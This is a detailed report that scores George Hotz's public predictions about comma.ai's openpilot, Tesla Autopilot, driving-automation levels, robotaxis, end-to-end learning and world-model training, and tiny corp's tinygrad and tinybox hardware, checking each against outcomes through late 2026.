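# George Hotz's predictions about self-driving cars, computing and AGI, scored

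## The 2015–2016 claim that comma.ai would beat Tesla Autopilot

George Hotz is an American programmer and entrepreneur who founded comma.ai, a driver-assistance company, in 2015 and tiny corp, an AI computing company, in 2023. He became famous at 17 as the first person to unlock the iPhone for use with any phone carrier, and later broke the protections on Sony's PlayStation 3. Before comma.ai he worked briefly at Google, Facebook, SpaceX and the AI firm Vicarious, according to Electrek. Since 2015 he has made a series of public predictions, many of them specific enough to check, about self-driving cars, AI hardware, artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) and the danger from AI.

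comma.ai's main work is openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software. It runs on a device that the owner adds to an ordinary car. The device films the road, and the software works the steering, accelerator and brakes through the car's own electronics.

Engineers sort such systems by level. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but a human must supervise at all times. At Level 3, the human may stop watching but must take over when the car signals. A Level 4 car drives itself without human supervision within a defined area or set of conditions, and a Level 5 car does so anywhere a person could. When nothing goes wrong, a passenger sees little difference between a Level 2 car and a Level 4 car, which is one reason people can learn so little from demonstrations.

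This report scores each prediction using Hotz's wording (as exactly as it survives), the date he made it, the deadline he set, and what had happened by December 2026. The verdict is right, partly right, wrong, still open, or too vague to score. A deadline is part of the prediction, so something that arrives four years late is a miss on the date even if the idea behind it was sound. The report scores people who forecast against Hotz the same way, which in this dispute mostly means Elon Musk.

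### The Acura, Mobileye and Interstate 405

In December 2015 Ashlee Vance profiled Hotz, then 26, for Bloomberg Businessweek. Hotz had made an Acura ILX steer itself, which he said had taken about a month. The Drive's *Google Beware?*, a report on the profile, lists the equipment: a laser-based radar, cameras, a 21.5-inch screen on the centre console and about 2,000 lines of code. The software recorded what drivers did and imitated it. Hotz had written no rules for following another car or avoiding a deer, and the Acura gave cyclists extra room because he had done so while it was recording. He wanted to build a world-class autonomous vehicle within five months, and eventually a kit for about $1,000. Electrek gave his target as Level 3.

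Hotz's quarrel with Tesla was about Mobileye, the Israeli company that supplied the vision chip for Autopilot, the Level 2 system Tesla had released that October. Hotz called Mobileye "absurd" and behind the times. In emails published with the profile, Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told him "I think you should just work at Tesla" and offered a multimillion-dollar bonus, payable once Tesla dropped Mobileye. Hotz turned the job down: "I'll ping you when I crush Mobileye." Mobileye's shares fell 7.24% in a day, which Korosec (2015), in *Tesla*, attributed to rumours that Tesla would switch to Hotz's product.

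In Reason's *Super Hacker George Hotz*, an interview from late 2017, Hotz said he had only ever promised "a better vision system than Mobileye, myself, in 3 months", and that he "kind of did that". This claim is too vague to score. He never said what the system had to be better at, and he gave the interviewer no measurement. Mobileye was also selling to nearly two dozen carmakers, so "better" could mean better on one Acura in California or better across all those companies' cars.

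The narrow account leaves out some of what he said in 2015, though. He told Bloomberg that he would film the Acura outperforming a Tesla on the Golden Gate Bridge, where poor lane markings gave Autopilot trouble, and post a second video of it on Interstate 405 in Los Angeles as a message to Musk. Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot vs comma.ai* (2016) describes the freeway drive as a reported bet that the Acura would beat a Model S, with a video to follow "in a few months".

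Musk and Hotz disagree about what happened to the bet. *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years* (Korosec, 2015) reports Musk's account, in which Hotz's system would have had to hold its lane along the 405 from Los Angeles to San Diego. Musk said he declined because he suspected Hotz could make it work on one stretch of road but doubted it would work everywhere. Hotz told Reason that Musk had changed the deal at the last minute, from a contract with fixed completion criteria to an option to buy the system if he liked it. Both accounts could be true if the men were negotiating over who would carry the risk, and by 2017 Hotz conceded that it might have been "a legitimate misunderstanding".

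The video had not appeared by April 2016. comma.ai instead posted a new challenge on Twitter, to build the first vehicle that could cross the Golden Gate Bridge without human intervention. The original boast had also included the bridge, but the new challenge was much easier because it dropped the long freeway drive and the requirement to outperform a Tesla. When pressed about it in 2017, Hotz said both systems could cross without an intervention and added, "We both win." His prediction was wrong on the terms he first set.

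The five-month goal came due in May 2016. At the end of that month comma.ai took the Acura to an autonomous track day at Thunderhill, a circuit in northern California, and Alex Roy rode in the back seat for The Drive's *Can George Hotz “Win” Self-Driving Cars?*. The car's $50,000 GPS unit had failed. The Acura went round at just 35 mph with its steering wheel shaking and put two wheels in the dirt at the last turn. It did the same on the next attempt, then completed a clean lap. Hotz had taught the car the track only the day before, by driving a lap or so, and he said they were there for fun. The result was impressive for five people with $3.1 million, but the car was nowhere near a world-class autonomous vehicle, so that goal counts as wrong too.

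### Tesla's reply and Musk's own forecast

Tesla's *Correction to article* (2015), published the day the profile came out, called it "extremely unlikely" that one person, or even a small company without extensive means of validation, could produce an autonomous driving system fit for production cars. Tesla said that a demonstration on a known stretch of road was easy, and that it had managed one two years before, but that the hard part was going from 99% correct to 99.9999% correct.

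The arithmetic is the best argument anyone made against Hotz that month. A system that is 99% accurate makes one mistake in a hundred decisions, and one that is 99.9999% accurate makes one in a million, so the developer has to remove all but one in ten thousand of the original errors. A demonstration ride for a journalist is far too short to expose errors that rare. Hotz's month of work showed that he could reach 99% cheaply, but it was almost no evidence about whether he could reach 99.9999%.

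Musk then told Korosec that self-driving was not "a one-guy-and-three-months problem" but "more like, thousands of people for two years". He expected Tesla to have "complete autonomy in approximately two years", or by about December 2017. He said he meant a car that was less likely to have an accident than a human driver and that reached Level 4, then the top of the US road-safety regulator's scale, at which a car handles an entire trip by itself. Fifteen months earlier, he had predicted it would take five or six years.

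He also allowed regulators a further year or more, so his forecast should be judged by whether Teslas were able to drive themselves in 2017, not by whether they were doing so on the streets. They could not, so the forecast was wrong. *This Man Wants To Open Source Your Car* (Zaleski, 2017) reported that August that Musk was still promising full autonomy through future software upgrades, and a few months later Reason put both Autopilot and openpilot at Level 2. Musk was right that one man could not do the job in three months. Hotz came to agree, telling Reason that he had grown to respect what Musk had said about validation and engineering practice.

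Musk's advice in the same interview was much better than his forecast. He thought Hotz would end up with a product competitive with Mobileye if he built a small company, raised money, hired people to do validation testing and put up with a few years of dull bug-fixing, which is roughly the path comma.ai took.

### The comma one

By the spring of 2016, Hotz had told The Drive that comma.ai would offer a $1,000 kit by the end of the year, and that anyone who could "set up a piece of IKEA furniture" could install it. The other people Roy asked at Thunderhill didn't believe it.

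In September he unveiled the comma one at the TechCrunch Disrupt conference in San Francisco. Electrek's *Comma.ai claims to have packaged the Tesla Autopilot* reported that it was a small unit with a camera that replaced the rear-view mirror, and that it cost $999 plus $24 a month for the software. "It's Mountain View to San Francisco without touching the wheel," he told the audience, according to Brown's *Comma.ai's $999 Add-On Brings Tesla Autopilot to Other Cars*. He rated it "about on par" with Autopilot. The Drive's *How George Hotz’s $999 Autonomous Driving Tech Actually Works* says he was comparing it with Autopilot version 7.

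By now he was making a smaller and far more sensible claim than he had in December. California's motor vehicle department had sent him a cease-and-desist letter in January, and he argued in his defence that the comma one fell outside the state's rules for self-driving cars because a driver had to monitor it constantly. On 20 October he wrote that it "will not turn your car into an autonomous vehicle". He had dropped his Level 3 target and now had a Level 2 product for certain Hondas and Acuras, which he said matched Tesla Autopilot, also a Level 2 product.

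On 27 October the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sent Hotz 15 questions about the comma one. It wanted answers by 10 November and mentioned penalties of up to $21,000 a day for a late or incomplete reply, according to Engadget's *Geohot cancels his self-driving add-on amid legal scrutiny* (2016). The agency asked for the installation steps, the user instructions and an explanation of what would happen in a car that the device didn't support. It also saw "a high likelihood" that some drivers would use the product beyond its intended purpose. That concern had some basis, since a Tesla driver had died with Autopilot engaged five months earlier.

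Hotz cancelled the comma one on Twitter the next day, while in Shenzhen. He wrote that the agency had opened "with threats" and that he would rather build technology than deal with regulators and lawyers.

NHTSA did not directly stop Hotz from meeting his date. It had "strongly" encouraged him to delay sales until he could ensure that the product was safe, and The Truth About Cars' *These Are The 15 Questions That Caused George Hotz to Cancel* (2016) points out that this left him free to sell it later. Fortune's *This Self-Driving Car Startup Just Shelved Its Device* (2016), a Reuters story, adds that NHTSA could have prohibited sales if it had found the device defective, so the threat had some basis. But the agency had made no such finding. In Transport Topics' *NHTSA Scared This Self-Driving Entrepreneur Off the Road* (2016), its spokesman said the decision to cancel was Hotz's own. The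 Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicle Company Shuts Down in Fear of Regulation* (2016) took a similar view, and suggested that he was partly scared off by having to sign his answers under oath.

Hotz later told Reason that comma.ai might have sold 1,000 units at a profit of $400 each, and that this $400,000 was less than a lawsuit would have cost. If those numbers are right, cancelling was a reasonable business decision, but he also seems to have promised the public a product without budgeting for the questions any maker of car equipment could expect.

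On 30 November 2016, comma.ai released openpilot as free code, along with plans for the Neo, a phone-based device that hobbyists could build to run it. Korosec (2016) reports in *This Famous iPhone Hacker Is Releasing His Self-Driving Software Into the Wild* that openpilot offered lane keeping and adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, on certain Hondas and Acuras. Hotz has since argued that this was effectively the comma one for free, and that people could build it for well under $1,000.

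That argument has some merit, but the promise was a kit as easy to assemble as flat-pack furniture, not a set of plans on GitHub. In August 2017 Hotz counted 73 people driving with openpilot. The predicted shipping date was wrong. A $999 device did eventually go on sale, and by 2020 comma.ai was selling one called the Comma Two.

### How openpilot compared with Autopilot

comma.ai had described the code it released in November 2016 as "on par with Tesla Autopilot at launch". Read closely, that is a claim to have matched a product that was then 13 months old, and at the time it rested on comma.ai's word.

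Much better evidence came four years later. Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that buys and tests products, compared 18 driver-assistance systems in 2020. Seventeen came built into cars that it had bought anonymously, and the other was a Comma Two running openpilot in a Toyota Corolla. Testers drove every car on a track in Connecticut, with lane markings repainted to imitate awkward real roads, and several times round a 30-mile public loop. Consumer Reports' *Active Driving Assistance Systems* (2020) gives these overall scores, on a scale that ran to 100:

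| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Comma Two with openpilot | 78 |
| Cadillac Super Cruise | 69 |
| Tesla Autopilot | 57 |
| Ford/Lincoln Co-Pilot 360 | 52 |
| Toyota/Lexus Safety Sense 2.0 | 40 |

Consumer Reports tested the Comma Two and Toyota's factory system on the same model, a 2020 Corolla LE, and the add-on Comma Two scored nearly twice as high.

Of the 36 tests, 20 covered steering and speed control. The other 16 covered whether the system checked that the driver was watching the road, how clear its controls and displays were, and what it did when the driver stopped responding. openpilot did very well on those 16. Its infrared camera monitored the driver's eyes, and only Cadillac had anything as good. Tesla had no effective way of monitoring the driver directly, took too long to sound its first warning, and resisted the driver's steering so firmly that it discouraged corrections.

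The two systems were close in driving performance. Tesla came first at handling merges and splits in the road, with the Comma Two just behind, and both were among the best at staying in lane. openpilot accelerated and braked harshly when it was supposed to hold a steady speed, offered only one following distance, and switched off if the driver touched the accelerator. Consumer Reports did not evaluate automated lane changes, automated parking or active safety systems, and did not count crashes. The results suggest that comma.ai had built the better supervised system by Consumer Reports' standards, but that Tesla's car drove at least as well in the tests.

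The result still raises doubts about Tesla's 2015 statement. If "autonomous driving system" included Autopilot, which Tesla was defending in the same post, a small company had taken less than five years to do what Tesla called extremely unlikely. Tesla could reply that it meant cars that need no supervision, which comma.ai had not built by 2020. Carmakers had not put openpilot into production vehicles either; owners added it themselves.

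Hotz's claim of parity with Autopilot was partly right. In September 2016 he had no outside evidence for it, and the device it described never reached a customer. But by 2020 his company had matched Autopilot on the ordinary work of a Level 2 system and surpassed it in some respects. He was more modest about the wider contest, telling Reason in 2017 that "Tesla's always going to be a little bit ahead of us" because it had started earlier.

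## Whether driver assistance would stay at Level 2

By 2019 Hotz was presenting Level 2 as a virtue. "We are proud right now to be a level two system," he said in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *George Hotz*, the first of his three long interviews with Fridman, an AI researcher. Hotz blamed himself for comma.ai's unclear messaging in its early days. He said that any Level 4 product would need new hardware and wouldn't arrive as a "magical OTA upgrade" (an over-the-air software update). In 2020 he went further, telling Fridman that the only difference between Level 2 and the levels above it "is who takes liability". He didn't want the liability, so he said he would stay at "level two forever".

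Hotz's forecast was only about his own product. In the same 2020 conversation, he said he thought Level 3 was possible on highways, with the driver free to use a phone but given about five seconds to take over. When Fridman pressed him for a date for full self-driving, he settled on "the later part of the 2020s". He also said that comma.ai would not have won until it solved Level 5. So he expected the technology to advance beyond Level 2 and comma.ai to keep selling it as Level 2.

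The forecast has been right about comma.ai so far. The project's GitHub page, *openpilot*, still describes the software as an upgrade to a car's driver assistance system. Mercedes-Benz began selling a Level 3 system for slow motorway traffic in Germany in 2022, so it would have been wrong to predict that all privately owned cars would stay at Level 2, but Hotz didn't predict that.

His point about liability describes the business well but leaves out the engineering. A company that accepts responsibility for a car's mistakes has to pay for them, so it can afford to do so only when they are rare. His point also fits poorly with what he told the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2019, that comma.ai's long-term plan was to become a car insurer, because insurers take on liability as their business. He would use driving data to pick out the safest drivers, offer them low premiums and leave the bad ones to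 Geico.

### Why he wanted to sell a supervised product

In 2020 Hotz said comma.ai's mission was to "solve self driving cars while delivering shippable intermediaries". The intermediate products brought in revenue, but he also thought they tested whether the company's work was useful. A Comma Two cost about $1,200 with its car interface, and nobody would pay that for something useless. A company without revenue, like Waymo or Cruise at the time, had to judge itself by milestones it had chosen. Hotz repeated a remark from the forum Hacker News that you can meet any milestone you set and still be "infinitely far away" from a self-driving car.

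This is a reasonable argument for selling things, but sales show whether people like the product, and a very good cruise control would sell every year without getting any closer to driving itself. In 2019 comma.ai was spending about $200,000 a month, earning about $100,000, and hoping to be profitable by the middle of 2020. In the 2020 interview Hotz said it was profitable, having raised just $8.1 million, so by his account that forecast was right. But openpilot was still making far too many mistakes to drive alone.

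Drivers pay less attention to supervising a system as it improves. Musk had said that Tesla didn't need to monitor its drivers. Hotz called that "stupid" and argued that a system that fails only once every thousand miles needs monitoring most of all. He offered to bet $10,000 that Tesla would ship driver monitoring before it shipped Level 5. He was right, because Tesla turned on monitoring through its cabin camera in 2021. In 2026, comma.ai compared phone use on 71 devices before and after it improved its phone detection, and found a significant drop while openpilot was engaged.

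Hotz's other bets in 2019 were about deadlines, and he was right. He told Tesla investors who expected a robotaxi fleet by the end of that year, "I'll bet against that." He also offered to bet any amount, at even odds, that the companies promising Level 5 cars for 2020, 2021 or 2022 would fail to deliver them. He had noticed that the industry had made similar promises for 2017 and 2018, evidence that many better-funded people were ignoring.

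### A hundred miles and a hundred thousand

Hotz's most useful numbers are about disengagements, when the human takes over from the driving system or the system hands control back. In 2020 he said that openpilot had an unplanned disengagement about every 100 miles, compared with about every 10 miles perhaps a year earlier. He thought it would need to reach 100,000 miles between disengagements.

The gap is a factor of a thousand, or three more tenfold gains. If openpilot had kept improving tenfold each year, it would have reached 1,000 miles in late 2021, 10,000 in late 2022 and 100,000 in late 2023. Hotz didn't make that forecast. He said even exponential improvement would "still take a while" because the gap between the best system and a human was large.

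His starting figure is rough but plausible. In 2019 he had said openpilot had about 1,000 weekly users and made "tens of thousands of mistakes a week". If that meant 20,000, each user saw about 20 mistakes a week, or one every 10 miles for someone driving 200 miles a week.

There was good reason to doubt that the pace would last, because Hotz wanted to learn from disengagements and a better system produces fewer of them. If the 2,000 or so people who used openpilot each day in 2020 drove 30 miles apiece, comma.ai would collect 600 examples a day at one disengagement per 100 miles, but fewer than one a day at one per 100,000 miles. To keep collecting as many examples, it would need ten times as many users for every tenfold gain in reliability, and by 2023 it had only about 5,000 daily users.

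The later data don't allow a clean comparison. comma.ai published reliability reports and set a goal of 1,000 hours between failures, or 50,000 miles at an average of 50 mph. But in those reports it counted separate fault events in the software's logs, and a car can take a bend badly without logging a fault. By 2026 the company was judging its driving models partly by how often people chose to use them.

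openpilot did not reach the target in 2023. In its release notes for *openpilot 0.11* (2026), comma.ai wrote that its earlier driving models, when left to choose their own speed, "did not reliably drive at reasonable speeds on the highway". Drivers would have to correct a fault like that much more often than once in 100,000 miles. Hotz had promised no date for the three gains, so he missed no deadline. He was right that the gap was large, and that judgement was much more careful than the five-month goal he set in 2015.

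### The bet on end-to-end learning

Hotz's main technical prediction was that end-to-end learning would win. In this approach, a developer trains one neural network to turn camera images into driving decisions, with no hand-built steps in between. The usual alternative in 2019 was two systems, one that converted camera images into a list of cars, people and drivable areas, and another that used the list to plan a path.

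Hotz thought the list was the weak point. On the Lex Fridman Podcast that year, he gave the example of a bush beside a junction. A human driver knows that a car may be behind it, but neither a list of visible objects nor a map of drivable area includes that possibility. An engineer can add a category for hidden areas, but must then decide which ones matter, since what is behind a house does not. Hotz said he could come up with ten more examples. comma.ai's own network passed along 1,024 numbers whose meaning it had learned for itself, and nobody at the company could say what each one stood for.

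By 2020 Tesla was training a network to do many separate tasks, such as detecting lanes and stop signs, and had specialist teams for each. Hotz compared this to starting a chess company and hiring a "Bishop guy". DeepMind's AlphaZero had learned chess as a whole by playing against itself. Hotz thought driving would also be learned as a whole, and he predicted that Tesla would "come around to my way".

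It did. Hotz noted in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for George Hotz* (2023) that Tesla was moving toward an end-to-end approach. Early in 2024, Tesla released version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, which replaced most of its hand-written code for city driving with a neural network. Hotz's prediction was right and is probably his best about cars. He made it when Tesla had far more engineers and data than he did.

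He also made a stronger claim, which was wrong. In 2019 he said that anyone who accepted his argument about the list would realise that what Waymo and Cruise were doing "is impossible". He said the only strategy that works was gathering data from ordinary customers, as Tesla and comma.ai did. In 2020 he called end-to-end learning the only solution for Level 5, but when Fridman questioned this, he withdrew it and said only that end-to-end learning would be much easier. That October, Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in one part of Arizona, using lidar (a laser-based sensor), detailed maps and separate perception and planning. This design was good enough to operate there without a driver, but Waymo has since moved more of its driving to learned models, so its later success isn't clear evidence for the older design.

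comma.ai had mixed results with its own deadlines. Hotz said in 2019 that openpilot would get a model without lane lines before version 1.0, and comma.ai began shipping one in 2021. That forecast was right. In 2020 he hoped to do the same within a year for acceleration and braking, which he considered harder than steering. Five years later, in *openpilot 0.10* (2025), comma.ai still listed this as a goal for version 1.0, and end-to-end speed control was still in an optional setting called Experimental mode. He missed that date badly.

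### Training inside a learned simulator

Good drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so recordings of them contain few examples of recovering after drifting toward the edge. This is a well-known flaw in training a network only to copy recorded drivers. On the road, the network's small errors take it into situations it wasn't trained on, where it makes bigger ones. It has to practise driving and recovering, which it can do safely in a simulator.

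Hotz rejected simulators that worked like video games. He said in 2019 that realistic graphics were achievable, but that the other cars also had to behave as if real people were driving them. He wanted a simulator that learned from real driving, and comma.ai had described a crude one in a 2016 paper. In 2020 he became excited about MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned its own model of a game and used that model to plan. He said that MuZero, with a few tweaks, was the solution to self-driving cars.

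For years comma.ai used a simpler method, which it calls reprojective simulation. The software warps real video to show what the camera would have recorded from a slightly different position. This worked for steering, but it could simulate only small changes in speed, and the driving network learned to exploit flaws in the warped images. *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, comma.ai's companion post to a 2025 paper of the same name, describes both this method and its replacement, the world model. A world model is a neural network that predicts the next camera images from the current ones and the car's actions.

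*comma.ai openpilot* dates version 0.11 to 17 March 2026. It was the first version to train the driving network on video and driving plans that both came from a world model. The training works like this:

1. comma.ai trains a compressor to shrink each pair of images, one from a narrow camera and one from a wide one, from 196,608 numbers to 16,384.
2. It trains the world model, which has 2 billion parameters, on 2.5 million minutes of video from users' cars. That is almost five years of non-stop driving. The model receives two seconds of past video, one second of video from further ahead in the drive, and the car's movements. From these it generates the missing stretch, up to seven seconds long, one frame at a time. Because it knows where the drive is heading, it can also suggest how to get there.
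3. A much smaller network, the driving policy, takes control inside this generated video. comma.ai deliberately disturbs its steering, accelerator and brakes so that it goes off course.
4. The world model suggests the actions that would bring the car back, and the policy learns to predict them. comma.ai then uses the updated policy to generate more practice drives.

comma.ai believes that this made openpilot the first robotics system in customers' hands to have learned entirely in a learned simulation. The practical gain was in speed control. Starting from a stop on an empty simulated highway, the new model was much more confident about picking a suitable speed than its predecessors. People running the nightly test version also began to prefer Experimental mode to openpilot's ordinary cruise control. That is encouraging, although people who install nightly builds are probably keener on experiments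 than most drivers.

In 2023, Hotz said he wanted to train the driving policy in a simulator using reinforcement learning, in which a network tries things and receives rewards. He planned to base the reward on whether a human would disengage the system. comma.ai has built the simulator he wanted, but the training method it described in 2026 for version 0.11 is closer to imitation, because the policy learns to match the world model's suggestions.

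Some outside evidence supports the rest of his plan. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0*, published in November 2026, describes using reinforcement learning inside a world model to improve a driving network that was already end-to-end. In simulation, the retrained network had fewer collisions and completed more scenarios than the leading end-to-end system that Xiaomi compared it with. This supports the method but doesn't show how much safer a car would be on the road.

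### "Might take a year, might take 10"

Fridman asked Hotz in 2023 how close comma.ai was to solving self-driving. Hotz said the team had prototypes of the system he wanted and was "a couple bug fixes away", though it might also need more data and computing. He estimated that it "might take a year, might take 10."

The year ended in mid-2024 with openpilot still at Level 2. The ten years end in mid-2033, so the forecast is still open. It is not very informative, since it covers both imminent success and another decade of work. It also ends about three and a half years after the window he gave in 2020, which closes at the end of 2029 and is also still open. The remark about bug fixes was too optimistic, since comma.ai took about two years to ship its first driving model trained with a world model and described the result as a completely new training architecture.

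He was more consistent about the race with Tesla. In 2019 he said Tesla would "win level five" and comma.ai would get there one to two years later, and in 2023 he gave the same gap. Nobody has a Level 5 car yet, so the prediction is still open. Tesla added "Supervised" to the name of its consumer system in 2024, and the robotaxi service it launched in Austin in June 2025 began with an employee in each car.

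comma.ai has grown, but it is still small. It had about 700 daily users and supported 45 car models in 2019. *comma.ai openpilot* puts the 2026 figures at more than 20,000 users, at least 325 car models and over 300 million miles. The current device is the comma four, a compact successor to the phone in a plastic case that the company was selling in 2019. Hotz predicted in 2020 that openpilot would eventually have more users than Tesla Autopilot, just as Android overtook the iPhone. He set no date, so that is still open as well, but Tesla has sold millions of cars and comma.ai is nowhere near it.

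### Driverless taxis

Hotz predicted that driverless taxi companies would fail. "I do not think level four autonomous cars are viable," he said in 2020. He questioned whether the technology would ever exist, but said his main objection was to the product. He argued that a Waymo was perhaps 20% slower than a competent Uber driver because it stopped for everything. It might be cheaper, but riders could already save money by taking a slower trip with UberPool, and he thought only about 15% of them did.

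The UberPool comparison was weak. People who choose a shared ride also accept strangers in the car and detours to collect them, so UberPool's small share of rides doesn't measure how many people would accept a slightly slower trip alone. The comparison also leaves out anyone who would prefer a car without a driver.

Riders did want robotaxis. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reported in November that Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week. Waymo also found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Openpilot's total distance is similar, but a human supervised every mile. Hotz's claim that Level 4 cars weren't viable was wrong about both the technology and what passengers would choose.

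He had been more accurate in 2019, when he distinguished "level four, Chandler, Arizona" from "level five, New York City". He thought Waymo could achieve the first by 2020 or 2021, and it did. The second is still a long way off, even for Waymo. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, but it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Its cars kept operating on city streets.

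Hotz was also right about Cruise. In 2019 he said it was three years behind Waymo and that he would be really surprised if it ever jumped ahead. He thought its main value was as General Motors' insurance policy against a Waymo monopoly. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

His economic argument is still unresolved. Uber is hard to displace because a newcomer has to attract drivers and riders at the same time. A robotaxi company needs only riders and money, so Hotz expected rivals to buy cheap self-driving cars and flood cities with them, as scooter companies had done, until nobody made a profit. He also doubted that Waymo could earn back its spending, which he put at $10 billion in 2020. Half a million rides a week is good evidence that people want driverless taxis, but it doesn't show whether Waymo can recover its spending before competitors push fares down.

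## Forecasts about AI hardware and the arrival of AGI

Hotz started tiny corp in 2023 because he feared that a few large companies would control most of the world's AI computing. Nvidia made the graphics processors (GPUs) that nearly everyone used to train neural networks. Its closest rival, AMD, sold cards whose specifications suggested better value for money, but hardly anyone used them for AI. In *the tiny corp raised 5M* (2023), published that May, Hotz gave the company's goal as "to commoditize the petaflop". A petaflop is a thousand trillion arithmetic operations a second. He wanted people to be able to buy that much computing cheaply from many competing makers, and he saw spreading it widely as a safeguard.

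A few weeks later, he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that tiny corp would first match the speed of PyTorch, the software most researchers use to build neural networks, on both Nvidia and AMD chips, with far less code. It would then build its own chip. He gave no date for either step.

### Matching PyTorch with less code

tinygrad is tiny corp's open-source software for running and training neural networks on many kinds of chip. Hotz began it as a toy project in October 2020. His main idea was to keep the list of basic operations very short, because someone has to write and tune fast code for each operation on every new chip. PyTorch had about 2,000 of these routines, and its version 2.0 offered a reduced set of 250. Hotz put tinygrad's total at about 25, although his founding post said 12, so he was probably counting differently.

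Some of the 25 operations change each number in an array separately, some combine two arrays of the same size, some shrink an array (by adding up its rows, for example), and some only rearrange it. Matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of the computation in a neural network, isn't one of the 25. tinygrad builds it from them by repeating each matrix to fill a three-dimensional array, multiplying the matching numbers in the two arrays, and adding up the results along one dimension.

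tinygrad also delays its calculations. If a programmer asks for a × b + c, PyTorch in its ordinary mode multiplies a and b, writes the answer to memory, reads it back, adds c and writes again. tinygrad does nothing until the program needs the result. By then it can see both steps and merge them into one, which saves a trip to memory and back. PyTorch 2.0 has an optional compiler that does something similar, so tinygrad's advantage is mostly that it does this with much less code.

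In June 2023 tinygrad had 2,700 lines of code, and Hotz said it was competitive on speed only on the Qualcomm chip inside comma.ai's device. There it ran the driving model twice as fast as Qualcomm's own library. In *Five years of tinygrad*, Hotz (2025) wrote that it had grown to 18,935 lines by the end of 2025 and that it "outperforms PyTorch on many workloads".

His forecast was partly right. Tinygrad's code has grown sevenfold but is still tiny for the field. He is the only source for the speed claim, and "many workloads" falls short of the parity he aimed for. He also expected "probably 5 more years" of work on tinygrad, which would continue until about 2030.

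The chip forecast is still open. Hotz wrote in the same post that "only a fool begins by taping out a chip," that is, by sending a finished design to the factory. He had said much the same in 2023, so he hasn't changed the plan, but he hasn't come close to testing it.

### AMD and the MLPerf benchmark

tiny corp's first public target was to get AMD into MLPerf, a competition in which companies train the same set of models and compare their times. AMD had never appeared in it, and Hotz blamed its software. In *the tiny corp*, his pitch for the company, he compared one Nvidia A100 with ten of AMD's 7900 XTX gaming cards. The ten cost slightly less and had almost four times the raw speed. But when he ran AMD's own demonstration programs in a loop, they crashed the machine.

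Hotz often changed his mind about AMD in public. In 2023 he announced on YouTube that he was giving up on the company, heard back from its chief executive, Lisa Su, and told Fridman a week later that he was leaning toward AMD again. In March 2024 TechPowerUp reported that he was having so much trouble with the cards' firmware that tiny corp seemed ready to abandon them. Hotz then gave 70% odds that AMD would release some of the firmware's source code. AMD had not done so when TechPowerUp reported on the matter again later that month. Hotz doesn't seem to have specified which parts or by when, so the forecast is too vague to score. Tiny corp eventually offered customers a choice between a red machine with AMD cards and a green one with Nvidia's.

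tiny corp met the MLPerf target in June 2024. Its computers "appeared running tinygrad on MLPerf Training 4.0", according to *tinybox*, tinygrad's guide for their owners. The red machine was among the entries, so Hotz's prediction that tinygrad would put AMD hardware on the list came true about a year after he made it.

By the end of 2025, AMD had given tiny corp a contract to run a much harder MLPerf test on its MI350X data-centre chip. The test involves training Llama 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The contract is a striking change, given that Hotz had called AMD's software terrible, but it is evidence only that AMD thought tiny corp might succeed.

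### The tinybox promise

The tinybox is tiny corp's computer for running AI models at home or in an office. Hotz told Fridman it would cost $15,000, offer almost a petaflop, plug into one wall outlet and be quiet enough for a living room. He also said it would run the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, then Meta's largest open model, at five to ten tokens (words or parts of words) a second.

The 65 billion parameters barely fit in memory. At two bytes each, they take up 130 GB. Six 7900 XTX cards with 24 GB each hold 144 GB, which leaves 14 GB for everything else.

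The machine should be fast enough to meet Hotz's prediction. To produce one token, it has to read all 130 GB of parameters from memory once. Hotz promised more than 5 TB a second across the six cards, which is enough for about 38 tokens a second. That is an upper limit, because it assumes that all six cards read at full speed at the same time. If they took turns, as they do in the simplest way of splitting up a model, the machine would read at the speed of one card, or 960 GB a second, and produce about seven tokens a second, which is still within his range.

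The machine could not reach its advertised computing speed on a single standard American outlet. Its six cards can draw 355 watts each, or 2,130 watts in total, before the processor and fans use any. An outlet at 120 volts and 15 amps supplies at most 1,800 watts, and the specification that accompanied Latent Space's *Commoditizing the Petaflop*, a 2023 interview with Hotz, allowed 1,600 for the whole machine. The limit matters less for chatting with a model than for training one, because the cards spend much of a chat waiting for data from memory, and an owner could turn their power down without losing much speed.

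tiny corp put the tinybox on direct sale on 26 August 2024, with 13 in stock, according to Wccftech's *TinyCorp TinyBox AI systems retail AMD RX 7900 XTX at 15k*. Tom's Hardware's *AI accelerator tinybox pro goes up for preorder for $40,000* (2024) gives the computing speeds, and TechPowerUp listed the red machine's parts.

| | Promised, June 2023 | Red tinybox, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $15,000 | $15,000 |
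| Computing speed | Almost a petaflop | 0.738 petaflops |
| GPU memory | Over 100 GB | 144 GB |
| Power | One wall outlet | Two 1,600-watt power supplies |

The promise was partly right. Hotz held the price for 14 months, and the machine had the memory and bandwidth that the 65-billion-parameter model needed. But 0.738 petaflops is too low to count as "almost" a petaflop, and the two power supplies show that the machine could not run at full load from a single outlet. The green machine reached 0.991 petaflops, but it cost $25,000.

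Hotz had also wanted owners to chat with the largest language model they could have at home, but by the time the tinybox went on sale, the largest models had become too big for a single machine. Meta had released Llama 405B a month earlier, and at two bytes per parameter it needs 810 GB of memory, which takes six red tinyboxes.

The petaflop seems closer to being a commodity than it was in 2023, when Hotz put the price of 20 petaflops at about $1 million, or $50,000 per petaflop. The red tinybox brought that down to about $20,000. tiny corp has since opened pre-orders for the exabox, a $10 million computer in a shipping container. daily.dev's *Tiny Corp begins accepting pre-orders for their $10M Exabox* reports that the exabox should complete a training run of 3 × 10²⁴ operations in ten weeks at half its peak speed. That implies a peak of about 1,000 petaflops, at $10,000 per petaflop. tiny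 corp hopes to ship the first ones in the middle of 2027.

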